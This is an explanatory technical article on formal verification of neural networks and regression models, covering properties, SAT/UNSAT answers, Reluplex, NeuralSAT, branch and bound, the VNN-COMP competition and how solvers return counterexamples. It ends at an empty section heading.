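# Solver-generated counterexamples for neural networks and regression models: what they establish and what they do not

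## Models, properties and solvers

Neural network verification tries to determine, by calculation, whether a trained model behaves as required on every input in a given range. A program called a verifier takes the model and a precise statement of the requirement. It either proves that the model meets the requirement throughout the range, finds an input on which the model fails, or stops without an answer. The failing input, together with the model's output, is a counterexample. The same approach works for simpler models that predict a number, such as linear formulas and decision trees. How much an engineer can learn from a single counterexample depends on exactly what the verifier checked.

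### Trained models

A trained model is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. Training adjusts the constants inside the function until its outputs roughly match a set of examples. The constants then stay fixed, so the same input gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, treat a network as a mapping from n input numbers to m output numbers. A greyscale photograph can be an input because it can be written as a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255.

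A regression model outputs a quantity, such as a distance or a dose, whereas a classifier outputs a category. The classifier usually computes a score for each category and chooses the one with the highest score.

A neural network computes its function in layers. Each node in a layer multiplies every value from the previous layer by a constant (a weight), adds the products and another constant (a bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes a whole layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i·V_(i−1) + B_i), where V_i lists the values in layer i, W_i holds the weights and B_i the biases. The final layer often leaves out the ReLU so that the network can output negative numbers.

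The smallest example has one input and two hidden nodes, and it computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x = 3 this gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −2 it gives 0 − 2 = −2. The output equals the input for every x, but proving this requires considering positive and negative x separately. A network with hundreds of ReLUs requires a great many such case distinctions, which cause most of the difficulty of verification.

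### Properties

A property is a claim that every input meeting one condition (the precondition) gives an output meeting another (the postcondition).

Suppose a regression model f predicts a car's braking distance from its speed and the grip of the road. We would expect the prediction not to fall as the speed rises. As a property, this says that f(a, g) ≤ f(b, g) for any two speeds a and b with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 130 km/h and any grip g between 0.1 and 1. The ranges and the ordering of the speeds form the precondition, and the inequality between the two predictions is the postcondition. An input here consists of both speeds and the grip, and the model runs once for each speed. If it predicted 51 metres at 80 km/h and 50 metres at 82 km/h with the same grip, that would be a counterexample. We can recognise it without knowing the car's real braking distance, so properties can be used to test a model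 at inputs for which no measurement exists.

Many properties are simpler and only bound the output. For *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella trained a small network to predict the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. In all 141 training examples, the tip was within 0.35 metres of the centre. The network's typical error was 2.4 centimetres, which they considered very satisfactory, but their verifier found joint angles for which the network predicted a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre. The tightest limit the verifier could prove was 0.575 metres.

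A commentary on that work, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), argues that range properties are a bit dull because a line of code after the network can clamp the output to the permitted range. Clamping does enforce the range, but the clamped prediction would still be wrong. It also doesn't help with the braking model, where 51 and 50 metres are both ordinary distances but are in the wrong order.

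### From "every input" to "some input"

Write P(x) for "x meets the precondition" and Q(x) for "the model's output on x meets the postcondition". The property then reads:

for every x, if P(x) then Q(x).

A claim about every x can fail in only one way: there is some x for which it is false. And an if-then claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. So the property is false exactly when this is true:

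for some x, P(x) and not Q(x).

The solver receives this second formula, called the query. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the same switch, in which the goal is a statement about all inputs but verifiers in practice search for one input that violates it. The statement is true exactly when no such input exists, so a claim about infinitely many inputs can be replaced by a search for one set of values, which solvers handle well. For the braking model, the solver searches for values of a, b and g in the permitted ranges with a ≤ b and f(a, g) > f(b, g).

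A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. Because the query describes a counterexample, a satisfiable query means that the model violates the property, which is the reverse of what a newcomer would expect. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, follows the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each specification in the contest defines a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists.

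### Solvers and their three answers

The oldest solvers of this type work on pure logic: given a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", they look for an assignment that makes the whole formula true. An SMT solver (for *satisfiability modulo theories*) extends this to formulas about numbers or other data. Leofante and colleagues illustrate the method with a formula that has three parts, all of which must hold:

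x ≥ y, and (y > 0 or x > 0), and y ≤ 0.

The solver first replaces each comparison with a letter: A for x ≥ y, B for y > 0, and C for x > 0. The last part, y ≤ 0, becomes "not B". The logical half of the solver then satisfies "A and (B or C) and not B" by making A true, B false and C true. The arithmetical half checks whether any numbers satisfy x ≥ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0 together. It finds, for example, x = 1 and y = 0, and the solver returns those values.

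If we add a fourth requirement, D, that x < −1, the logical half proposes that A, C and D are true and B is false. This time the arithmetical half finds no solution, because no number is both above 0 and below −1, and it returns the conflict: C and D cannot both hold. Once that fact is added to the formula, no assignment is left to try, so the solver has proved that no solution exists. A neural network can be encoded in the same way, with its weights and biases expressed as linear equations and each ReLU as an "or" between its two cases.

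A solver's answer to a query is one of these:

- **SAT**: a violating input exists, and the solver supplies it.
- **UNSAT**: no violating input exists, so the property holds.
- **Unknown**: the search ended undecided, because time ran out or the method was too coarse.

VNN-COMP's scoring gives an idea of how the field weighs these answers. A correct SAT or UNSAT earns 10 points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, they accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. This is practical because anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it (a replay), while an UNSAT answer comes with nothing so easy to check.

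### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it settles every query of the kind it accepts, given enough time. Katz and colleagues define soundness more strictly, requiring SAT answers to be correct too.

A sound verifier can be quite crude. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example that needs no ReLU. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the output be z = y₁ + y₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so z = 2x₁ and never exceeds 2. A verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity misses the cancellation. It computes that y₁ and y₂ can each reach 2, and concludes that z is at most 4. It can therefore verify that z ≤ 5, but it has to return "unknown" for z ≤ 3, which is also true, so it is incomplete, though still sound.

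Splitting the range of each input at zero and bounding the four quarters separately fixes this. In the quarter where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ at most 1, so z is at most 3. The bounds for the other quarters are 3, 1 and 1, so the same crude arithmetic now proves the property. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks work in broadly this way, splitting either the input range or the two cases of a ReLU until every piece is settled.

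In practice, whether a complete verifier reaches an answer depends on the kind of network and the time allowed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of the verifier PyRAT by its developers, who call it complete for ReLU-based networks. That claim does not cover other kinds of network. Even for ReLU networks, verification may take a very long time. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method to be quick on all of them, and a complete verifier with a time limit will sometimes answer "unknown".

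Some tools are unsound, too. SobolBox, an entrant in 2026, samples the permitted inputs, searches further around those that gave the highest and lowest outputs, and answers UNSAT if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since the true extremes may lie outside that range. This doesn't affect the violations the tool finds, because anyone can check them by running the model on the input.

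### Failed tests and adversarial examples

An ordinary test runs the model on one chosen input and checks the output. If the input meets the precondition and the output violates the postcondition, the test refutes the property just as conclusively as a counterexample found by a solver. A solver searches for such an input instead of relying on someone to choose it. If a sound verifier returns UNSAT, the property holds for every input that meets the precondition, whereas passing tests show only that it holds for the inputs tested.

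In practice, some verifiers combine testing with solving. NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, starts with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to a violation. A verifier's counterexample may well come from one of these searches, but it disproves the property just as one found by solving would.

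Around 2014 researchers found that tiny changes to a correctly classified image could make a state-of-the-art network misclassify it. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example, and it is a counterexample to a specific property, local robustness. Given an input x₀ of correct class c and a distance ε, a classifier is locally robust at x₀ if it assigns class c to every x within distance ε of x₀. A common distance is the largest change to any single input number, which makes the precondition a small box around x₀. The postcondition is that class c scores higher than every other class, so the solver searches for a point in the box where some other class scores at least as high as c.

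An adversarial example is a counterexample to this robustness property for one x₀ and one ε. An adversarial image at distance 0.03 from x₀ refutes robustness at ε = 0.05 but does not show whether the model is robust at ε = 0.01. The two braking predictions in the wrong order are a counterexample but not an adversarial example, because they involve neither a class nor a correct starting point. A regression model can also have a robustness property, for example that the output changes by at most δ when the input changes by at most ε.

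### A short history

The first attempts at rigorous verification of neural networks date from the early 2000s, and Leofante and colleagues trace most of them to avionics. Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm network had three neurons in its hidden layer. According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools several years later could still handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Their solver, Reluplex, extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLUs directly. In 2017 it proved properties of a family of 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Those networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are still in the competition, where the largest network in 2026 had 138 million. The winner in both 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN,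 uses graphics processors to compute bounds on a network's outputs and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, combines similar techniques, and a team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### File formats

Verifiers usually read the model from a file in ONNX, a common format for storing a network's operations and weights, and the query from a separate file in a language called VNN-LIB. Keeping them separate lets a verifier use the same model file that engineers deploy. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the language had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants, and that it did not precisely define what a query meant. The first version also assumed one network with one input and one output.

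That last restriction rules out a direct statement of the braking property, which compares two runs of one model. People got around it by merging two copies of the network into a new ONNX file, but then the file under verification was no longer the file in use. Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced on 14 December 2025, allows several networks in one query, as well as multiple inputs and outputs and conditions on hidden layers. Leaving out the line that gives the version, the braking query looks like this:

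```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))
(assert (and (>= A[0,0] 0.0) (<= A[0,0] C[0,0]) (<= C[0,0] 130.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] 0.1) (<= A[0,1] 1.0) (== A[0,1] C[0,1])))
(assert (> B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

A and C each hold a speed followed by a grip value, and B and D are the two predicted distances. The "equal-to" line states that both declarations refer to the same model, so the verifier can reuse results about one copy for the other. The last line negates the postcondition by requiring the lower speed to have the longer predicted distance.

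VNN-LIB 2.0 also requires each query to state which kind of numbers it concerns. The type "float32" means the rounded arithmetic that computers perform. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers instead. The type "real" explicitly allows this, but the answer may not hold for the model as it runs. ONNX still lacks a formal definition of what its operations compute, so VNN-LIB 2.0 lists what such a definition would have to supply and builds on that. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a 2.0 version, and four in the second track existed only in 2.0. One of those four tests monotonicity, the general form of the braking property, on the collision-avoidance networks.

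## How a solver finds a violating input in a neural network

Once a verifier has read the model and the query, it has to search for a violating input. The search is easiest to follow on a network small enough to solve by hand:

y = ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75), for x from 0 to 1.

The property is y ≤ 0.72, so the query asks for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y greater than 0.72.

### Solving the example by hand

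A ReLU is active when its input is positive, in which case it outputs the input unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs zero. If the input is exactly zero, both cases give zero. The first ReLU in the example takes x as its input, and x is never negative, so it always outputs x. The solver therefore has to consider the two cases separately only for the second ReLU.

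If the second ReLU is inactive, then x ≤ 0.75 and y = x, so the output exceeds 0.72 when 0.72 < x ≤ 0.75. If it is active, then x ≥ 0.75 and y = x − 4(x − 0.75) = 3 − 3x, which exceeds 0.72 when x < 0.76. The violating inputs are therefore 0.72 < x < 0.76, and the output peaks at 0.75 when x = 0.75.

Suppose an engineer tests the network at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The outputs rise to 0.7 at x = 0.7, then fall to 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and every test passes because all the violations lie between x = 0.7 and x = 0.8. A solver can find them without a grid because the network is a straight line in each of the two cases. It can calculate where the line exceeds the limit and return an input from there, such as x = 0.75, where y = 0.75.

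### Writing the network as constraints

For a larger network, a solver needs the same information as a list of constraints. Katz and colleagues give each ReLU a pair of variables: b for the weighted sum going in, and f for the value coming out. The example then looks like this:

```
b1 = x
b2 = x - 0.75
f1 = max(0, b1)
f2 = max(0, b2)
y  = f1 - 4*f2
0 <= x <= 1
y  > 0.72
```

The solver's constraints include one equation for each weighted sum and one "max" constraint for each ReLU. Any values that satisfy all the constraints describe a run of the network that breaks the property, and the value of x in that run is the violating input.

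Without the two "max" lines, this would be a linear problem, and standard methods solve very large linear problems quickly. But each "max" line allows two cases, either b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0. The naive approach is to try every combination of cases and solve the linear problem that each one leaves. Two ReLUs give four combinations, two of which are the cases from the hand solution. In the other two, the first ReLU is inactive. If the second is also inactive, x and y must both be 0. If the second is active, x must be at most 0 and at least 0.75, which is impossible.

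A network with n ReLUs yields up to 2^n linear problems. For a network with 300 ReLUs, like those for collision avoidance, that is about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues report that this growth also occurs in practice, so the naive approach works only for very small networks.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Better methods usually avoid most of these combinations, but the problem is still NP-complete. This means a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

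If a network has any violating input, it has one short enough to check quickly by replaying it through the network. The *Reluplex* paper argued that the check is easy because one replay is enough. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, noticed a gap in this argument. An input is a list of real numbers, and the argument does not rule out a network whose only violating inputs take impossibly long to write down. They closed the gap by proposing the state of each ReLU, active or inactive, instead of the input. Fixing these states leaves a single linear problem, and a known theorem guarantees that if such a problem has a solution, it has one of manageable length.

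To show that the search is hard, Katz and colleagues turned a classic logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" and asks for true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

If at least one part of the clause is true, the inner sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. If every part is false, the result is 0. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the query is whether the total can reach n. Any verifier that could answer such queries quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

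A network's input can also be a value such as 0.4, which represents neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values by having the network compute ReLU(ε − p) + ReLU(p − 1 + ε) for each input p and a small number ε, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. This fails because p = 0.4 gives 0, which is allowed. Requiring the result to equal ε excludes these values, because between 0 and 1 only p = 0 and p = 1 give ε. Sälzer and Lange, who repaired this half of the proof too, saw no reason to doubt the theorem. They also showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, a fast method exists however many inputs the network has, because the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs is then limited too.

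### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex delays splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, which starts from values that violate some of the linear constraints and fixes the violations one by one.

Simplex keeps its equations in a table called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of non-basic variables. The program can change a non-basic variable directly (an update), and the basic variables then follow from the equations. If a basic variable is outside its permitted range, the program rearranges the equations to swap it with a non-basic variable that can still change in the direction needed (a pivot). It then updates the out-of-range variable, which is now non-basic. This may push another variable out of range, which the program then repairs. If a variable is out of range and no non-basic variable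 in its equation can change in the direction needed, the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex also tolerates violated ReLU constraints temporarily, letting f differ from max(0, b). It repairs such a pair by changing either variable to match the other, again pivoting first if necessary.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose output always equals its input. The solver must find an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output y between 0.5 and 1. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ stand for ReLU(b₁) and ReLU(b₂). Every variable starts at 0.

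| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ − f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

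The third row of values shows how a pivot works. Reluplex measures the error in the equation y = f₁ − f₂ with an extra variable, a₃ = y − f₁ + f₂, which has to be 0. Raising y to 0.5 makes a₃ equal to 0.5. Since a₃ is basic, the program cannot change it directly, so it rearranges the equation to f₁ = y + f₂ − a₃. Now it can set a₃ to 0, and f₁ rises to 0.5 as a result. (The paper's own equations add f₂ instead of subtracting it, but f₂ stays at 0 throughout, so the steps are the same.)

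Reluplex found x = 0.5 without splitting the problem into cases where a ReLU is active or inactive. It made repairs one equation at a time, working backward from the required output to the input.

Repairing one ReLU can break another, and repairing the second can then break the first again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and, at five, splits the search into two cases. This threshold worked well in experiments. Reluplex first assumes that the ReLU is active and continues the search. If that leads to a contradiction, it tries the inactive case.

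Reluplex reduces the number of splits in two more ways. It uses the ranges of some variables to derive narrower ranges for others. If b's narrowed range is entirely positive, the ReLU must be active and needs no split. On the collision-avoidance networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often determined the state of all the others. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex undoes the last three together instead of working through their alternatives.

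Katz and colleagues compared several solvers on eight simple queries that had solutions, with a limit of four hours per query. The general SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second each, but ran out of time whenever it had to split. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

### Learning from contradictions

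SMT solvers usually combine a logical half with an arithmetical half, a design called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the logical procedure, and T for the theory that the other half handles, here arithmetic. Reluplex leaves its ReLUs to the arithmetical half. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this sacrifices much of what makes SMT solvers fast, especially their ability to learn from contradictions. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, gives the logical half one true-or-false variable per ReLU, which is true if the ReLU is active.

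They illustrate it with a network that has two inputs, x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −2 to 2, and two ReLUs:

p = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)

q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = −p + q − 1

The property is y ≤ 0. NeuralSAT first computes rough bounds: p is at least 0 and q is at most 2, so y might be as high as 1 and a violation is possible. It then assumes that q's ReLU is inactive. In that case y = −p − 1, which is at most −1, ruling out a violation. NeuralSAT therefore adds the clause "q is active" and drops the assumption.

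The clause forces q to be active, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ cannot be negative. That makes p at least 0.5, so p's ReLU must be active too, and NeuralSAT doesn't need to guess. With both ReLUs active, y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. This is another contradiction, and NeuralSAT has no guess left to withdraw, so the answer is UNSAT. If the last linear problem had had a solution, its values of x₁ and x₂ would have been the counterexample.

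In larger networks, a learned clause might rule out two particular ReLUs both being inactive. NeuralSAT can then skip every combination that breaks the clause for the rest of the search. It can also restart with a different order of guesses, for example after 300 steps, while keeping its learned clauses. Without them, a restart would only change the order. On one set of hard problems, NeuralSAT verified 53% more with clause learning and restarts than without them.

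### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers instead use a method called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the network's output over a region of inputs. If the bound proves the property there, the verifier discards the region. Otherwise it splits the region and bounds the output over each part. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the competition's winner does this.

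The main idea is to replace each ReLU by a pair of straight lines, one below it and one above. Suppose a ReLU receives a number z between ℓ and u. If ℓ and u are both positive or both negative, the ReLU is already a straight line and needs no approximation. If ℓ < 0 < u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any α from 0 to 1. α,β-CROWN works backwards from the output, substituting the appropriate line at each ReLU, until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs alone. Over a box-shaped region, such a bound reaches its extreme at a corner, which is easy to find.

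In the example network, the second ReLU receives z = x − 0.75 and counts negatively towards y. An upper bound on y therefore needs the lower line:

y ≤ x − 4α(x − 0.75).

With α = 0 this becomes y ≤ x, which allows y to reach 1 at x = 1. The verifier hasn't proved that y ≤ 0.72, but it does have a candidate. Running the network at x = 1 gives y = 0, however, so the violation exists only in the approximation. The search then continues as follows:

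- From 0 to 0.5, the second ReLU is always inactive and y is at most 0.5. The verifier discards this half.
- From 0.5 to 1, the bound is still 1, and the candidate is again x = 1. The verifier cuts this half at 0.75.
- From 0.5 to 0.75, the second ReLU is inactive, so y = x exactly. The bound is 0.75, at x = 0.75. The network really does output 0.75 there, so the verifier has a counterexample and stops.

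The solver never searches the range from 0.75 to 1, although that range also contains violations. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes that a branch-and-bound search ends at the first region with a confirmed violation and leaves the other branches unvisited. To return UNSAT, the verifier must rule out a violation in every region.

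The choice of α affects how tight the bound is. With α = 0.25, the x terms cancel and the bound becomes y ≤ 0.75 over the whole range, which is the best possible. That would prove the weaker property y ≤ 0.8 without any cutting, whereas α = 0 would require some. α,β-CROWN is named partly for these slopes, which it adjusts automatically to tighten its bounds. The β refers to a technique for including ReLU splits in the bound computation.

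With several inputs, the verifier also has to choose which one to cut. The simplest rule is to cut the one with the widest range. Li and colleagues often prefer to multiply the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the input with the largest product, since it affects the bound most. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of regions at once.

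The order in which the verifier visits the regions can affect how soon it finds a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small two-input example. Each region gets a score from the bounds. A positive score proves the property in that region, while a negative score leaves a violation possible. The first split produces regions with scores of −2 and −1.8. Ordinary branch and bound visits regions in the order they were created. The paper's method, Oliva, splits the −2 region first because its bound allows a worse violation, and finds a counterexample in one of the resulting parts. This takes two fewer rounds of bounding. On larger problems, Oliva also ranks regions by how many splits produced them, because more splits mean less approximation.

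On 690 problems with image classifiers, Oliva was up to 80 times as fast as existing tools, and it was especially efficient where a counterexample existed. Where none exists, the verifier must rule out every region, so the order matters much less. The scores come from an approximation and can be misleading, so one version of Oliva visits some unpromising regions early. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a similar ranking with Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising regions against neglected ones.

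### The quick search that comes first

Solvers find many counterexamples before computing any bounds. α,β-CROWN typically begins with projected gradient descent, adjusting a large batch of inputs step by step and moving any that leave the permitted range back to its edge. If one violates the property, the search ends. If none does, α,β-CROWN computes bounds once for the whole range and uses branch and bound only if those bounds are inconclusive. During branch and bound, it continues to search for violations within the smaller regions.

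In the example network, y rises with x up to 0.75 and then falls. A search that starts at x = 0.2 and takes steps of 0.01 finds a violation at 0.73, after 53 steps. With steps of 0.1, it alternates between 0.7 and 0.8 forever, jumping over the violations each time. Random sampling would work well here, because a hundred random inputs would all miss the violations less than 2% of the time. It does much worse when the network has hundreds of input variables and the violations occupy a tiny part of their range.

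Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks on which the quick search fails. They trained small classifiers to give the wrong answer at chosen inputs and the right one almost everywhere around them. They then attacked each network with gradient searches of 5,000 steps from 1,000 starting points and with a combination of other attacks. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples in cases where these attacks found no violation. In the two networks they examined closely, changing each input number of a planted counterexample by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the correct answer, while the search ranges extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

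An exhaustive search can find even such a narrow pocket, because it discards a region only after proving that the region contains no violation. But it may run out of time first. Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers, in seven configurations, 100 seconds for each problem. On three of the nine types of network, no configuration found any of the planted counterexamples, and the best result on any type was 65%. The verifiers were versions from 2023 and 2024, but the result is consistent with the hardness theorem, and the competition still includes a 2026 edition of the benchmark.

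### Which counterexample the solver returns

The query is only whether a violating input exists, so a solver can return the first one it finds. Which one it finds first depends on details of the search that are unrelated to the property.

On the example network, the violating input Reluplex returns can depend on which repair it makes first. Basic simplex handles ≤ and ≥ but not strict inequalities, so suppose the query is y ≥ 0.73. All variables start at 0, which breaks the equation b₂ = x − 0.75. The rules allow Reluplex to fix this by lowering b₂ to −0.75, and later repairs then raise y, f₁, b₁ and x to 0.73, giving the answer x = 0.73. The rules also allow it to raise x to 0.75 instead, and the repairs can then end at x = 0.75 and y = 0.75. Similarly, a gradient search that approaches from the left in steps of 0.01 stops at 0.73, while one that approaches from the right stops at 0.75.

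The counterexample a solver returns is not necessarily a typical violation, the most serious one, or the one closest to normal operation. An engineer who wants a particular kind has to specify it in the query.

Users often ask for the violation nearest to a given input, and Katz and colleagues describe how to approach it with repeated queries. If the input in the example is x = 0.5 and the solver may move at most δ from it, the answer is UNSAT for δ = 0.2, where the range ends at 0.7, and SAT for δ = 0.3. Repeatedly halving the gap between the largest UNSAT value and the smallest SAT value gives SAT at 0.25, SAT at 0.225 and UNSAT at 0.2125, so the nearest violation is between 0.2125 and 0.225 away. The exact distance is 0.22, and further queries would approach it as closely as desired. The method needs a solver's UNSAT answers because a failed gradient search would not show that the smaller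 range is free of violations.

Such queries overlap a great deal, so Elsaleh and colleagues reuse results from one query in later ones. If a combination of ReLU states cannot produce a violation within a distance of 0.3, it cannot do so within 0.25 either, so a verifier can rule it out in the second query without checking it again. It can't safely apply a result from the smaller distance to the larger one, because the larger range may contain violations that the smaller one lacks. On tasks with many related queries, this reuse made the verifier up to 1.9 times as fast.

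A user may also want the worst violation, the one with the largest margin, and finding it is an optimisation problem. Simplex has a second phase that improves a solution according to a given objective, but Reluplex omits this phase because it needs only some solution. α,β-CROWN does have an optimisation mode. When maximising y in the example, it should approach x = 0.75, where the output exceeds the limit by 0.03. Its bounds also show how much worse any undiscovered violation could be. If the best input so far gives y = 0.74 and the upper bound is 0.75, no input can give more than 0.75. Gradient search alone provides no such bound, since it may have stopped at a lower peak.

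Ladner and colleagues list one tool, NNV, that can construct the complete set of violating inputs instead of a single point when it can analyse the network exactly. In the example, that set would be the interval between 0.72 and 0.76.

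## Linear, polynomial and tree-based regression models

Most of the work in searching a neural network for counterexamples is working out which ReLUs are active. Many regression models contain no ReLUs, and their formulas pose different problems for a solver. The type of formula also determines whether one counterexample refutes the property for a single pair of inputs, for a whole box of inputs, or everywhere.

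### Linear models

A linear regression model multiplies each input by a constant (its coefficient) and adds up the results together with one more constant. Take

y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, for x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1,

with the property y ≤ 2.5. Raising x₁ always raises y, whatever the value of x₂, and raising x₂ always lowers it. The highest output must therefore be at the corner where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. There y = 3, so the model violates the property with a margin of 0.5, and no other input does worse.

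With n inputs the box has 2^n corners, but a program needs to run the model at only one. It picks the upper end of the range for each input with a positive coefficient and the lower end for each input with a negative one. If the output there is within the limit, the property holds throughout the box; otherwise, that corner is the worst counterexample. A general solver could instead return (0.9, 0.05), where y = 2.65, which would leave the size of the worst violation unknown.

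The violations are exactly the inputs where 2x₁ − 3x₂ > 1.5, which makes the output exceed 2.5. These inputs form a triangle in the corner of the square and cover about 2% of its area.

The signs of the coefficients determine the worst corner only if each input can vary independently. Suppose the precondition also requires x₁ ≤ x₂. This excludes the point (1, 0), so the highest remaining output is 1, at (0, 0), and the property holds. With linear conditions like this one, the worst case is still at a corner of the permitted region, and the simplex method can find it.

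For some properties, one counterexample to a linear model shows that the property fails across the whole input domain. Suppose y should never fall as x₂ rises. The inputs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4) violate this property because they give 1.4 and 0.8. The drop comes from the coefficient of x₂, which is −3 across the whole square, so any two inputs that differ only in x₂ also violate the property.

### Polynomial models

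A polynomial model also uses powers and products of its inputs. An example with one input is

p(x) = x³ − 1.5x² + 0.6x, for x from 0 to 1.

The solver has to keep x, x² and x³ consistent with each other. If they are treated as three independent inputs to a linear model, the worst value for each is x = 1, x² = 0 and x³ = 1, which gives an output of 1.6. No number has those powers, and the true maximum is 0.1. Keeping the powers consistent takes nonlinear arithmetic, in which variables multiply one another, and the simplex method alone can't handle it.

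Suppose the property is that p never decreases. The solver then searches for two inputs, a and b, with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 1 and p(a) > p(b). One answer is a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, because p(0.3) = 0.072 and p(0.7) = 0.028. As with the braking model, the counterexample is a pair of inputs, and it doesn't show whether the model is too high at 0.3 or too low at 0.7. An engineer who compared only p(0) = 0 and p(1) = 0.1 would have missed the problem.

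Because p is smooth, this property can also be checked with one input instead of a pair. The slope of p is 3x² − 3x + 0.6, and p can fall between two points only if the slope is negative somewhere between them. A solver can therefore look for an x where the slope is negative, such as x = 0.5, where it is −0.15. The slope is negative from about 0.276 to 0.724, which shows where p falls more precisely than the pair does. This doesn't work for decision trees, whose outputs jump from one value to another.

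### When the solver's answer is only nearly right

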